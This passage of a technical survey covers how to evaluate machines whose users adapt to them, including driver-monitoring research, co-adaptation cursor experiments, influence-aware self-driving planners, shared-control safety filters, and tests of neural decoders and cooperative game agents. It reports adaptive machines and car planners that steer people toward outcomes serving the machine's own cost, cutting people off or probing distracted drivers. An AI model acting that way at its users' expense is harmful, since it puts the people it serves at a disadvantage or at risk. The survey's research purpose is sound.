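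In November 2025, NHTSA presented early results from its research on driver monitoring, but it had not set a performance standard by the time of the NTSB's report. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, rates monitoring systems using its own procedure, which includes attempts to defeat them, for example by attaching a weight to the steering wheel to imitate a driver's hand. A script can represent what users have learned in this case, because once someone has noticed a trick or a habit, a tester can reproduce it without a responsive user. A tester could also replay the San Antonio driver's glances to any camera-based monitor, but someone must observe users to discover such behaviour.

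### What the system tells its driver

A driver's expectations also depend on a system's messages. Thill and Riveiro describe studies by Thill and colleagues, published in 2014 and 2018, of systems that recommend a route or a more economical way of driving. Drivers rated these systems more highly when the systems explained their recommendations. In the 2014 study, this held even when the explanation was false, such as a claim that the chosen route had less traffic when it had more. In the 2018 simulator study, explanations also made drivers more likely to follow the advice. The time drivers spent looking through the windscreen in the 2014 study depended on how intelligent the navigation aid seemed.

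The studies measured ratings, compliance and gaze rather than harm, and a response to a message during one drive counts as adaptation only if it lasts. They are still relevant to evaluation because they changed how users behaved without changing how the car steered or braked. If a manufacturer adds explanations or a more capable-sounding voice after testing a prototype, customers may behave differently from the test drivers. An explanation that makes people comply helps when the advice is good, but the false traffic reports suggest that drivers may not be able to tell when it is bad.

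### Experience can make users safer

Adaptation can also make a machine safer to use. People who practise with a machine often make fewer mistakes, so an evaluation that used only beginners could reject a machine that most users would soon handle well. DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, reports an experiment with 16 drivers who had learned to recognise situations where the automation would predictably fail. Before those failures, they changed how they monitored the road, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than they did when failures were unpredictable.

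Users can also become more cautious without training. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, an interview study of Tesla drivers, reports that drivers who had experienced sudden braking for no visible reason became more likely to switch the automation off. One said that his car had slowed from 80 to about 40 miles per hour on a clear road, and that he then did not use the system for about a month. These are drivers' own accounts, so they cannot show whether the change made anyone safer. A driver who stops using a faulty system avoids its faults but also loses any protection it offered.

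Adaptation seems most likely to help when users experience a failure often enough to learn from it or can see it coming. One surprise may not be enough. In the second Volvo experiment, the car drifted out of its lane halfway through the drive, and six of the 16 drivers did not correct it. A quarter of an hour later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag. Drivers might have learned from the drift to watch the steering, but they did not reliably learn that the car would fail to brake.

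An average improvement can also coexist with serious danger for a few people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experience reduces the crash risk of 95 percent of users to 0.6 times its original level, while the remaining 5 percent become complacent and face five times the original risk. The average is then

0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.82,

an 18 percent improvement, although one user in 20 is in much greater danger. The exoskeleton wearers also varied widely. The energy savings of fully trained participants ranged from 25 to 59 percent, and basic demographic information did not explain the difference.

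Small trials can easily miss such a minority. If 15 people use a machine and none has an accident, the true accident rate under the same conditions could still be as high as 18 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Most of the studies described here had groups of about that size.

### Novices, experts and people who have stopped paying attention

Trials with novices, with experts and with people who have used the machine for months therefore evaluate different coupled systems, even if the machine is identical. The novice trial can reveal confusion and poor coordination. Experts may do the same tasks easily but accept larger forces, or rely on the machine to do things it cannot. After months, users may also have changed where and when they use the machine, as the Tesla driver did when he stopped using the automation. Passing one trial is evidence of passing the others only if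 there is reason to think the relevant behaviour stays the same.

In the test of admissible abstraction, the set H must then include each person at every stage of learning they could reach while using the machine. This is demanding, but the evaluator does not have to model how people learn. A bound that covers novices, experts and complacent users is enough, if a workable machine can stay safe under it.

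Such a bound cannot assume that a supervising driver will respond promptly, since more than a quarter of the drivers in the later Volvo experiments did not respond in time. Victor and colleagues suggest either designing automation that does not rely on the driver, or making it unmistakable that the driver has to stay in charge. Under the first option, an evaluator could assume a driver who does nothing, and would not need to model attention and trust. But a driver can do worse than nothing. The participant who fell asleep in the first experiment woke up after the car had stopped itself in front of the obstacle, and when the experimenters asked for the brake, pressed the accelerator by mistake.

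## What happens when the user and the machine adapt to each other?

An exoskeleton wearer who practises with a fixed torque pattern has a fixed problem to solve. But many machines also adjust to their users. An exoskeleton may keep searching for a better pattern. A decoder is a program that estimates a user's intended movement from muscle or brain signals, and engineers may retrain it on the user's latest signals. The user and the machine are then part of each other's environment, so each one's environment changes as the other learns.

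In the last section, θ stood for what the user has learned. Let φ stand for the settings that the machine adjusts. In simplified form, the two then learn according to

dθ/dt = p(θ, φ)
dφ/dt = q(φ, θ),

where p is the user's learning rule and q is the machine's. Where they end up can depend on both rules. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, in *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics*, contrast this with a single learner that improves in small steps. If a single learner settles at a stable point, no small change would improve its performance. With several learners whose results depend on one another's choices, there is no such guarantee.

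### A cursor, a bar and a hidden machine

The same researchers tested how people adapt to a learning machine. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, recruited participants online and asked them to move a cursor left or right to make a bar on the screen as short as possible. The height of the bar depended on the cursor's position, h, and on a number m that the machine chose and the participant could not see. The bar showed the participant's cost,

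c_H = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125,

while the machine tried to reduce a different cost,

c_M = ½m² + h² − hm.

If the machine holds m fixed, the participant's cost is lowest where its slope with respect to h is zero, h − m/3 + 2/15 = 0, so the participant's best response is h = m/3 − 2/15. The machine's best response to a fixed cursor is m = h.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions that are best responses to each other, so neither side can gain by changing its action alone. Putting m = h into the participant's best response gives h = m = −0.2, where the participant's cost is 0.144.

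In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side leads. It chooses its action knowing how the other side, the follower, will respond. A participant who leads can count on the machine to set m = h, so the cost to minimise is

c_H(h, h) = 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096.

The participant's cost is lowest at h = 0.2, where it is 0.080. The machine's cost is 0.02 at both equilibria, so here leading lowers the participant's cost without raising the machine's.

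Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments, each with a separate group of 20 participants. The screen and instructions were the same in all three, but the machine's learning rule differed.

### A faster machine left people better off

In the first experiment, the machine repeatedly moved m in the direction that reduced its own cost:

new m = m − α(m − h).

The experiment tested seven adaptation rates, α, from 0 to 1. At 0 the machine kept m at −0.2, and at 1 it copied the cursor immediately. As the rate rose, the participants' typical play moved from the Nash equilibrium to the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. At the slowest rate, their actions differed significantly from the Stackelberg point but not from the Nash point, and at the fastest rate the reverse was true.

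This is probably because people judged each movement by its effect on the bar. When the machine is slow, the bar shows the effect of the cursor alone, but when it is fast, the bar also reflects the machine's response, so a participant can find the Stackelberg point without knowing that a machine is involved. Chasnov and colleagues point out that if people had also learned by gradient descent, adjusting h as though m were fixed, changing the machine's speed would not have moved the points where both could settle. The result therefore depends on how both people and the machine learn.

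The slowest condition is weaker evidence about co-adaptation, because a machine with α = 0 does not learn. The researchers had also set m to its Nash value, so the participants only had to find the best response to a constant. However, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) found other evidence that people reach Nash equilibria in movement tasks. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, pairs of people playing games of force and effort mostly did so. When one person played both roles, one with each hand, the two hands cooperated.

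The second experiment gave the machine a simple user model. The machine added a small constant to m and measured how far the participant's cursor moved in response. It then chose its best policy, a rule that sets m for each cursor position, assuming the participant would keep responding that way. The participant adapted to the new policy, and the machine measured again, for ten rounds.

In theory, this process leads to an equilibrium where each side correctly predicts how the other responds. By the published cost functions, the machine's cost there is about 0.043, more than double its cost when it copied the cursor. The participant's cost falls to about 0.060. An accurate user model can thus leave the machine worse off, because the user adapts to how the machine uses the model. The experiment only partly supported the theory. The machine's policies moved significantly towards the predicted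 equilibrium, but the shift in the actions was not significant.

### How the machine reached its own optimum

In the third experiment, the machine used the policy m = Lh and learned the slope L. It tried two slightly different slopes in consecutive trials, compared its own costs, and adjusted L in the direction of lower cost. It did not estimate what the participant wanted.

The participant's cost under this policy is

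(½ + 7L²/30 − L/3)h² + (2/15 − 22L/75)h + 0.096.

When L is 5/11, the middle term disappears, so any movement of the cursor away from the centre makes the bar taller. The participant's best choice is then h = 0, which makes m = 0 too. This brings the machine's cost to its minimum, zero. The participant's cost is 0.096, which is 20 percent more than at the Stackelberg point where play began. Participants can choose the best available position at every moment and still end up worse off, because the machine controls which position is best.

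Over ten rounds, the participants' actions moved significantly from the Stackelberg point towards the machine's optimum. The machine's final costs did not differ significantly from the lowest possible value, though a test with 20 people could miss a small difference. The slopes still differed significantly from the predicted 5/11.

The same equations show how a test with a recorded user could go wrong. Suppose an evaluator records a participant who has settled at h = 0.2 while L is 1, then replays the recording as the machine learns. Against a fixed cursor, the machine's cost is h²(½L² − L + 1), which is lowest at L = 1. L therefore stays at 1, and the evaluator would predict that the participant's cost stays at 0.080. With a live participant, the machine reduces L and the participant's cost rises towards 0.096. If any cost above 0.09 counted as harm, the machine would pass with the recording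 but fail with a live participant. This false pass is dangerous, unlike the error in Froese and Di Paolo's model, where a recording made a successful pair fail.

An evaluator could still use a bound here. If the cursor stays at the centre, m is 0 whatever the slope, and the participant's cost is 0.096. So no policy of this form can hold the cost above 0.096 for someone who does at least as well as leaving the cursor alone. An evaluator who could accept that cost would need to know only that people reach this modest standard, not how they learn.

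### From a screen to a vehicle

The game leaves out most of what makes vehicles dangerous. Each side controlled one number, and the cursor had no momentum, so it could not overshoot as an aircraft with delayed controls can. Participants also saw their exact penalty throughout and could explore freely because bad choices harmed nobody. A driver has no display of crash risk and cannot try out bad positions to learn how risky they are. Most drivers also crash too rarely to learn from their own crashes. The experiments lasted 10 to 14 minutes, so they did not measure habits that form over months.

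Chasnov and colleagues also report variations with differently shaped cost functions. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2025) later published the work under the same title in *Scientific Reports*. Isa (2024) simulated a larger version of the first experiment, in which the simulated person chose 64 numbers and the machine chose 128. Slow machines again led towards the Nash equilibrium and fast ones towards the Stackelberg equilibrium. This suggests the pattern does not depend on having a single cursor, but the simulated person followed a learning rule the researchers had chosen.

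*Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* provides some evidence from a physical machine, a robot that assists wrist movements while estimating how the user weighs the costs of the task. Twenty people alternated between two-minute trials with assistance and one-minute trials without it. In a representative participant's trials, the estimate rose and then levelled off within about 20 seconds, which the paper describes as an apparent Nash equilibrium. People and adaptive machines can evidently settle quickly when they share a physical task, but the machine may settle into a harmful pattern as easily as a helpful one.

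### Cars that plan for a driver's response

A machine can also choose its actions for the effect they will have on people. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that does this for a self-driving car. The planner influences the drivers of other cars, not the car's own user, but a machine could plan to influence its user in the same way.

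A poster by Sadigh and colleagues sets out the calculation. The car chooses its plan u_R to maximise its own reward, R_R, while predicting that the driver will choose the plan u_H that maximises the driver's reward, R_H:

best u_R = argmax R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))
u_H*(x, u_R) ≈ argmax R_H(x, u_R, u_H).

Here x is the starting state, and "argmax" means the plan that gives the highest reward. The researchers estimated the driver's reward from examples of human driving. The car replans at every step, so it can adjust when the driver does something unexpected.

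With this planner, a simulated car merges in front of a driver to make the driver slow down. At an intersection, it backs up slightly to get the driver to go first. These manoeuvres emerged because the predicted responses helped the car reach its goal, not because anyone programmed them as signals. In a user study, people drove a simulated car near one controlled by the planner, and Sadigh and colleagues concluded that the planner could change people's driving as intended.

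A planner that can influence drivers in general may still be unsafe with a particular driver. Suppose an automated car merges 10 metres ahead of a driver who is travelling 5 metres per second faster. If the driver immediately brakes at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by 6.25 metres before the speeds match. If the driver takes one second to respond, the gap would have to shrink by 11.25 metres, so the cars collide unless the driver brakes harder. A planner that treated the driver as a moving obstacle would have merged behind. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, a later journal version, describes that older approach as "physically safe" but defensive and hard for other drivers to read.

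Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), including one of the planner's designers, warned that cars using this kind of reasoning were becoming more aggressive, cutting people off or edging forward at intersections to go first. When researchers program a car to optimize only its own safety and driving quality, its plans don't account for the inconvenience to others. Similarly, the machine in the third cursor experiment gained while its partner lost, because its cost function did not include the partner's.

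The planner treats the car as the leader and the human as the follower. Sadigh (2017) explains in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* that this simplifies a game in which both sides try to influence each other. The simplification lets the calculation run in nearly real time, but it may not stay accurate. When the machine in the first cursor experiment responded quickly, people in effect became the leaders. Drivers who learn that automated cars always yield might likewise start to pull out in front of them. A single-session study is unlikely to reveal this change.

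In other work, Sadigh made the car act partly to learn about the driver. For example, it might edge towards the next lane to see whether the driver there slows down. The planner rewards moves that are expected to reduce the car's uncertainty about the driver's style, and in a user study this identified driving styles more accurately than passive observation. But if the driver is distracted, the same test puts them in a situation where they need to be paying attention. Sadigh acknowledges that robots can endanger people by relying on inaccurate learned models, and the thesis includes an analysis of how errors in the learned reward affect safety.

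### Including the machine's estimate in the safety analysis

A machine that learns about its user acts on an estimate of that user. A safety analysis that treats the estimate as fixed can miss sequences of actions that mislead the machine.

Suppose a car starts with a 50 percent estimate that its driver is attentive, and stops issuing reminders when the estimate exceeds 90 percent. A touch on the wheel is four times as likely from an attentive driver as from a distracted one. One touch raises the odds that the driver is attentive from 1:1 to 4:1. A second raises them to 16:1, or 94 percent, if the car treats the touches as independent evidence. A distracted driver who touches the wheel twice out of habit will then get no reminder. An analysis that tests every possible driver action, but only with the estimate at 50 percent, will miss this case.

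The remedy is to treat the estimate as part of the state. If b is the estimate, its next value is

b_next = U(b, x, u_h),

where U is the machine's learning rule, x is the physical state and u_h is the user's action. The evaluator then looks for a safe set of pairs (x, b) instead of safe values of x alone. The backward search described earlier for the worst case still applies, and it now covers actions that harm the user by misleading the machine. It can also make the machine less cautious where that is justified, because the analysis can take account of what the machine will learn before it has to commit itself. The drawback is the extra computation that a larger state requires.

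In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) use a state of this kind in their general model of people interacting with machines. The state combines the state of the world, the machine's current understanding of the interaction, and the person's beliefs and intentions. They count a 2023 paper by Hu and colleagues among attempts to derive limits on people's actions from models of human behaviour, but say that getting guarantees that hold across many kinds of interaction remains an open problem.

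Bajcsy and Fisac extend the argument to generative models, such as chatbots, whose answers can lead a user to do something harmful. In their example, a chatbot that tells a child to heat food in a bowl should specify a microwave-safe bowl, because the child might otherwise use a metal one.

### When safety limits drift

A machine that shares control with its user needs limits on how much it may intervene. Designers often base these limits on measurements of the user, such as workload or trust. But the machine's assistance affects those measurements, so a fault in the assistance can change the limits meant to contain it. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) describes this problem in a simulated F-16 fighter.

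In their model, the aircraft receives the sum of the pilot's command and the automation's command. They define the pilot's workload as

w = y² + (dy/dt)²,

where y is the pilot's command, so large or rapid stick movements count as more work. A safety filter changes the automation's command as little as possible while keeping w between a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit is there because a pilot with too little to do may lose track of what the aircraft is doing. Both limits move during the flight, since some manoeuvres require more work than others.

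A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such limits can fail. Suppose the upper limit is always 0.1 above a running average of the pilot's workload, and the average lags the workload by 10 seconds when the workload rises steadily. Normal workload is 0.2. If a sudden fault would push it to 0.5, above the limit of 0.3, the filter intervenes. But if a fault raises the workload gradually, by 0.005 per second, the average stays 0.05 below the workload, so the limit stays 0.05 above it. After two minutes, the workload is 0.8 and the filter has not intervened. A fixed limit of 0.3 would have triggered the filter after 20 seconds.

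Uzun and Yildiz separate the limits from the assistance by running a second simulation alongside the flight. It starts from the same state when the automation is switched on and follows the same target, but its simulated pilot flies without assistance. The workload limits come from this unassisted flight, so a fault in the real assistance cannot move them. The filter also keeps the assisted aircraft and pilot close to the unassisted pair. If e is the difference between their states, it changes according to

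de/dt = Ae + By_a,

where y_a is the automation's command, and A and B describe the aircraft and pilot. Without assistance, y_a is zero and the difference dies away, provided that the pilot and aircraft are stable together. The filter can therefore always meet its limits by switching the automation off. Uzun and Yildiz prove that a system that starts within the limits stays within them.

The filter was tested on a task where the simulated pilot had to make the aircraft's nose follow a moving target. The table shows how the typical tracking error changed compared with the pilot flying alone.

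| Assistance | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Growing bias | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Stuck at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter contained the effects of all four faults, but it also removed more than half the benefit of assistance that worked properly. Uzun and Yildiz compared it with their earlier method only for the growing bias. The earlier method based its limits on the assisted flight, so they shifted with the fault and let the growing command through, while the new filter's limits did not move.

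No human pilots took part. The simulated pilot followed the same equations as the unassisted pilot used to set the limits, so the test could not show what happens when a real pilot differs from the model. In the crossover experiments, operators changed how they responded when the machine changed, and these equations cannot represent that. The filter also needs the target that the pilot is trying to follow. This is easy to provide in a tracking task, but in ordinary flight or driving the machine would have to infer the user's intention, possibly from behaviour that the assistance has already changed.

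A user who relies on the assistance may also become worse at managing without it, so the model of the unassisted user can go out of date. Engineers could update the model by having pilots occasionally fly without assistance, but they could not do this with an exoskeleton wearer who cannot walk without the device.

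## What do tests of deep networks miss without a responding user?

Uzun and Yildiz tested their safety filter with a simulated pilot that followed fixed equations. Tests of deep networks often represent the user even less fully. Engineers rely heavily on these tests because a large network's behaviour is hard to predict. The usual tests fall into a rough order.

| Test | What stands in for the user | An error it can miss |
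|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on recorded data | Signals the user produced earlier | The most accurate network is harder to control |
| Proof about the network | A range of inputs | A permitted command is harmful in some situations |
| Proof about the network and plant | A bound on the user's input | User and network both correct the same error and overshoot |
| Replay of recorded traffic | Usually nothing; other drivers follow recorded paths | Someone would have reacted differently |
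| Simulation with responding agents | A program, if the user appears at all | Real people react in ways the program does not |

*Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems* (Liu, 2023) distinguishes testing, which samples a system's behaviour, from verification, which proves properties of it mathematically. For robots that work beside people, it describes three stages of testing. A person first watches a simulated robot in virtual reality, while sensors feed the person's movements back into the simulation. The real robot then works with a dummy, and finally with a person. This order reduces the risk of injury, but the dummy stage has no responding user. A fault that occurs only when the real robot and a responding person interact can therefore first appear in the final stage, when someone can get hurt.

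### Scores on recorded data

In the simplest open-loop test, engineers record signals from users, train the network on some of the recordings and measure its errors on the rest.

*Myoelectric Control for Upper-Limb Exoskeletons* (Costanzi, Dimo et al., 2026) reviews arm exoskeletons that measure the electrical activity of muscles through electrodes on the skin. It divides the control system into a decoder, which estimates the force or movement the wearer intends, a "shaper", which sets how much help to give, and a low-level controller, which drives the motors. In one of its examples, two decoders produce outputs with the same shape over time, but one output is ten times as large. A score that measures only shape, such as correlation, is the same for both. If both fed the same shaper, the wearer would get ten times as much assistance from one as from the other. The remedy is to calibrate decoders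 against something measurable, such as the torque at the joint.

A correctly calibrated decoder still leaves open how much help is safe. If the shaper multiplies the wearer's estimated force by β, the exoskeleton supplies a share

η = β/(1 + β)

of the total force, so β = 1 means that wearer and machine contribute equally. In one study that Costanzi and colleagues review, movement could become unstable when the assistance approached or exceeded the wearer's own force. Another found smooth movement at a share of about 0.55. Exoskeletons that adapt to support the weight of an arm or a load have stayed stable with a share near 1 in slow tasks. Costanzi and colleagues conclude that the limit belongs to the person and robot together, and perhaps to the way the shaper works, so no accuracy score for the decoder could reveal it. They suspect that delay in the muscles and the machine explains the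 instability, as it does for pilots, but nobody has yet shown that it accounts for the measured limits.

In the studies Costanzi and colleagues examined, researchers often validated learned decoders offline or in simulation, without a complete device working in real time. The experiments that included people mostly had few participants, nearly all of them healthy. Costanzi and colleagues want evaluations to cover stability, safety, fatigue and whether the robot does what the wearer intends, as well as decoder accuracy. They still accept offline tests, and advise engineers to tune the decoder first, then the motor controller, and to tune the shaper last, with a person in the loop or a validated substitute. This order is reasonable, since a decoder that cannot estimate force from a recording is unlikely to do better on a moving arm.

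### Decoders that a user can correct

Research on brain signals compares tests with and without a responding user more directly. In this research, a decoder reads the activity of nerve cells and moves a cursor. In an offline test, researchers compare the decoder's estimates with recorded hand movements. In a closed-loop test, the subject watches the cursor and can correct its movement.

Chase, Schwartz and Kass (2009) compared two linear decoders in *Bias, optimal linear estimation, and the differences between open-loop simulation and closed-loop performance of spiking-based brain-computer interface algorithms*. One was much more accurate offline, but its advantage could be far smaller in closed-loop control because subjects compensated for some of the weaker decoder's consistent errors. For example, if a cursor always veers 20 degrees to the left, a user can learn to aim 20 degrees to the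 right, but an offline test would still include the full 20 degrees as error on every movement.

This mistake makes a usable decoder look bad, and the test of admissible abstraction permits mistakes of that kind. Offline tests can also favour a setting that works worse in use. *A closed-loop human simulator for investigating the role of feedback control in brain-machine interfaces* (Cunningham, Nuyujukian and colleagues, 2011) reports an example from a decoder that counted nerve pulses in successive time bins. Offline analysis favoured bins of 100 to 300 milliseconds, but bins of 25 to 50 milliseconds worked better when people controlled the cursor through simulated nerve signals. An experiment with monkeys confirmed this result.

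A rough calculation suggests why. If a nerve cell fires randomly about 20 times a second, a 300-millisecond bin contains about 6 pulses, with a typical random variation of 41 percent, and a 50-millisecond bin contains about 1, with a variation of 100 percent. Longer bins give steadier estimates, but they also add delay. Averaging over a bin makes the information half a bin old, and holding the output until the next update adds about another half, for a total of roughly one bin. For someone making corrections at 3 radians per second, a 300-millisecond delay removes 52 degrees of phase margin, more than the 38 degrees the operator in the earlier example had to spare. A 50-millisecond delay removes 9. The delay matters much less offline, because nobody is waiting for the cursor to move.

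*Rapid control and feedback rates enhance neuroprosthetic control* reports a related experiment with two monkeys. The experiment separately varied how often the decoder moved the cursor and how often the monkey saw it move. Raising either rate improved control, and moving the cursor more often helped even when the visual feedback was slower.

In *Decoding arm speed during reaching*, one monkey moved a virtual arm using a neural-network decoder and two simpler decoders. With a linear decoder, the paths were straighter than those decoded offline, perhaps because the monkey watched the arm and re-aimed, or learned to produce clearer signals. The offline and closed-loop tests used slightly different versions of that decoder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the monkey's responses. Paths were straighter still with the neural network and with direct regression, so the monkey's corrections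 did not make all the decoders equally good.

Closing the loop does not always change the result. *Shaping the Dynamics of a Bidirectional Neural Interface* compared offline simulations with live runs of an interface that both reads neural activity and stimulates the nervous system. It found no significant difference in error, steps to convergence or a third performance measure (p-values from 0.17 to 0.5). This is encouraging for offline tuning, but it does not prove that simulations and live runs are equivalent.

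As a compromise, some researchers have a real person control simulated brain signals. Shin, Suma and He (2022) tested decoder and task settings this way with ten healthy people in *Closed-loop motor imagery EEG simulation for brain-computer interfaces*. They built the simulator because experiments with live brain signals are slow and expensive, while offline data lack the feedback through which user and system adapt to each other. *Validation of a non-invasive, real-time, human-in-the-loop model of intracortical brain-computer interfaces* proposes using a similar simulator to compare many decoders and settings, including bin width, in large groups of beginners.

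### What a proof about a network covers

A test samples some inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input in a range. Suppose a very small network receives signals a and b from two opposing muscles, each between 0 and 1, and calculates a motor command

y = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a).

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a simple bound gives y ≤ 2. A verification program can tighten this bound by splitting the problem into two cases. If a is at least as large as b, the second term is zero; otherwise the first term is zero, so y ≤ 1 in both cases. Programs that verify real networks combine bounding and splitting in the same way over thousands of units, which can take a long time.

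The proof rules out a command above 1 for any user whose signals stay in range. But it doesn't account for the wearer's posture, and a command of 1 might be harmless when the wearer is sitting but cause a fall mid-stride.

Choosing what to prove is also difficult. Verifiers often check that a network gives the same answer when its input changes slightly. Liu points out that this may be the wrong requirement for a network that predicts what a person is about to do. A small change in a hand's path can mean that the person has stopped reaching for one part and started assembling another, so the prediction should change. In Liu's experiment, prediction accuracy was 81.6 percent after 5,000 rounds of ordinary training. It was 58.5 percent when training added slightly altered movements and assumed that each kept its original meaning, and 92.0 percent when a human expert checked the altered movements.

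A stronger proof joins the network to a model of the plant. Let e be the machine's distance from its target. At each step the network makes a correction n(e), so that

next e = e − n(e).

Suppose a verifier proves that the correction is always in the right direction and between 0.3 and 0.8 times the size of the error. The error then shrinks by at least 30 percent per step, whatever the network's internal calculations. Now add a user who watches the same error and corrects 1.3 times its size. Acting alone, this user overshoots slightly but settles down, since the error is multiplied by 1 − 1.3 = −0.3 at each step. With the network correcting by 0.8 at the same time, the multiplier becomes

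1 − 0.8 − 1.3 = −1.1.

The error now changes sign and grows by 10 percent per step, reaching about 2.6 times its original size after ten steps. The proof about the network and plant is still correct, but it doesn't apply to this coupled system.

An engineer could extend the proof without modelling how the user learns. If users never correct by more than 1.1 times the error, the multiplier stays between −0.9 and 0.7, and the error shrinks. The engineer would still need evidence that real users stay within that limit with this machine.

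### Traffic that follows a recording

Developers of self-driving software often test it by replaying recorded traffic. The new software drives a simulated car, and every other vehicle repeats the path it took in the recording. This tests the network in a closed loop with its own car, since each steering command changes what the sensors pick up next, but the other drivers don't react to what the car does.

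A replay can produce a false alarm. Suppose that in the recording, the test car drove at 20 metres per second with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. If the new software slows the test car to 15 metres per second, the car behind drives through it four seconds later in the replay, although a real driver would probably have braked.

Replaying a recording can also produce a false pass. Suppose a recorded driver slowed down to let the original car merge. The new software hesitates for two seconds and then merges into the gap, which is still there because the recording cannot change. A live driver might have thought the hesitating car was waiting, and sped up. At 2 m/s², after two seconds the driver's car would be 4 metres further forward than in the recording and travelling 4 m/s faster.

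Both examples concern other road users, but the replay usually leaves out the self-driving car's own user. A supervising driver who felt the car hesitate might press the accelerator or grab the steering wheel, and a recording of surrounding traffic does not capture either reaction.

Some simulations replace the recorded paths with responding agents. The simplest agents follow a rule, such as keeping a set distance from the car in front. Others are deep networks trained to imitate recorded drivers. Testers often score the agents' realism by running the simulation many times from the same recorded starting point and estimating how probable the real outcome was, based on speeds, distances between cars, collisions and departures from the road. This is better than comparing one simulated path with one recorded path, because a driver at a junction may reasonably do several things.

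Even so, a high score mainly shows that the agents resemble the traffic in the recordings. If one driver in a thousand reacts dangerously to a hesitating car, agents that never do so can still match the other 999. And if the recordings include few automated cars, they provide little evidence of how people respond to such cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raised the same difficulty about changing the driving program after validating a simulator. Even with responsive traffic, a simulation leaves out the user unless it also models the person in the car.

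### Agents that trained without people

The clearest experiments on untested partners use a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen, put onions in pots and deliver soup for points. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built it for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Software agents often learn such games by playing with copies of themselves. This works well for competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake usually helps the agent, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. In Carroll and colleagues' example, an agent chooses a path that would score 8 if its partner played perfectly, but the partner errs and they score 1.

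The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used some of the recordings to train a network to imitate human players, then trained an agent to cooperate with that network. They trained a second imitation network on the remaining recordings and used it as a test partner. Agents that practised only with themselves or other agents scored very well together but much worse with the test partner. The agent trained with the first imitation network did considerably better with the test partner than those agents did.

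Sixty people then played, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model again scored significantly higher overall than the self-trained one (p = 0.01), although the effect was weaker than in simulation. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Self-trained agents behaved rigidly. In one ring-shaped kitchen, they relied on everyone walking round in the same direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

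Carroll and colleagues think the effect was weaker with real players because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them, which the simulated person could not do. Leaving out the user's learning therefore made the self-trained agents look worse than they were. A user model can also fail more drastically. A planning program did well with an exact model of its simulated partner, but with a model trained on other people's games, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game.

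The researchers excluded 41 games from the analysis, including ones in which people did nothing, stopped early or refused to cooperate. Many uncooperative players mainly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to find out where it would break. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over the self-trained agent fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Excluding those games is reasonable in a study of cooperation, but a safety evaluator would want to keep them because some real users also test a machine's limits.

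Later work tried to cover more kinds of partner. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of an agent trained only with partners who made onion soup, the most efficient recipe in that kitchen. When a person wanted to make tomato soup, the agent spoiled the plan. Training with partners who play well in different ways is not enough if none of them has unusual preferences. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained agents on deliberately different cooperation styles and tested them with 25 people, because people adapt to their partners in ways that are hard to predict. In the ring-shaped kitchen, its best agent scored higher than the 3.25 people averaged with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) also tested its agents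 with people, using 40 participants in the two most complex kitchens.

Carroll and colleagues had suggested that agents might cooperate better with people if they trained in a much wider variety of kitchens. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners. They trained six agents in randomly generated kitchens, saved each at an early, middle and late stage of training, and used these versions as partners of different skill for a new agent. The new agent also learned to predict what the game would look like one step later, which requires anticipating the partner's move to some extent.

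Seventy-three people each played one round with this agent and one with each of five alternatives. The agent earned significantly more points than any of the alternatives, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in the two kitchens used in the test, while four of the alternatives had trained specifically for the kitchen they were playing in. Zhang and colleagues used recordings of human play only to build simulated test partners, not to train the agent.

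So a machine can learn to cooperate with people without a model of any particular person, if its training partners respond in enough different ways. This weakens the case for always including a realistic user model in training, but it has less bearing on evaluation, since the researchers still needed people to find out how well the agent worked. Each round was short, and the score counted soups and did not measure injuries. Zhang and colleagues found that the agent predicted a person's movements more accurately when the pair was scoring well. If a similar pattern held in a physical robot, its predictions would be worst with the users who were struggling.

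### An exoskeleton trained on a simulated body

Simulation can work well even when it leaves out the user's learning. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, trained a deep-network controller for a hip exoskeleton without experiments on people. The simulation joined the exoskeleton to a detailed model of the body's muscles and skeleton, whose movement changed with the controller's torque.

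The researchers then tested the controller on a real exoskeleton worn by eight healthy people. It reduced their energy use by 24.3 percent when walking, 13.1 percent when running and 15.4 percent when climbing stairs, compared with not wearing the device. This is good evidence that a simulated body can be realistic enough for designing assistance, even when the simulation does not represent how a wearer learns to use the device.

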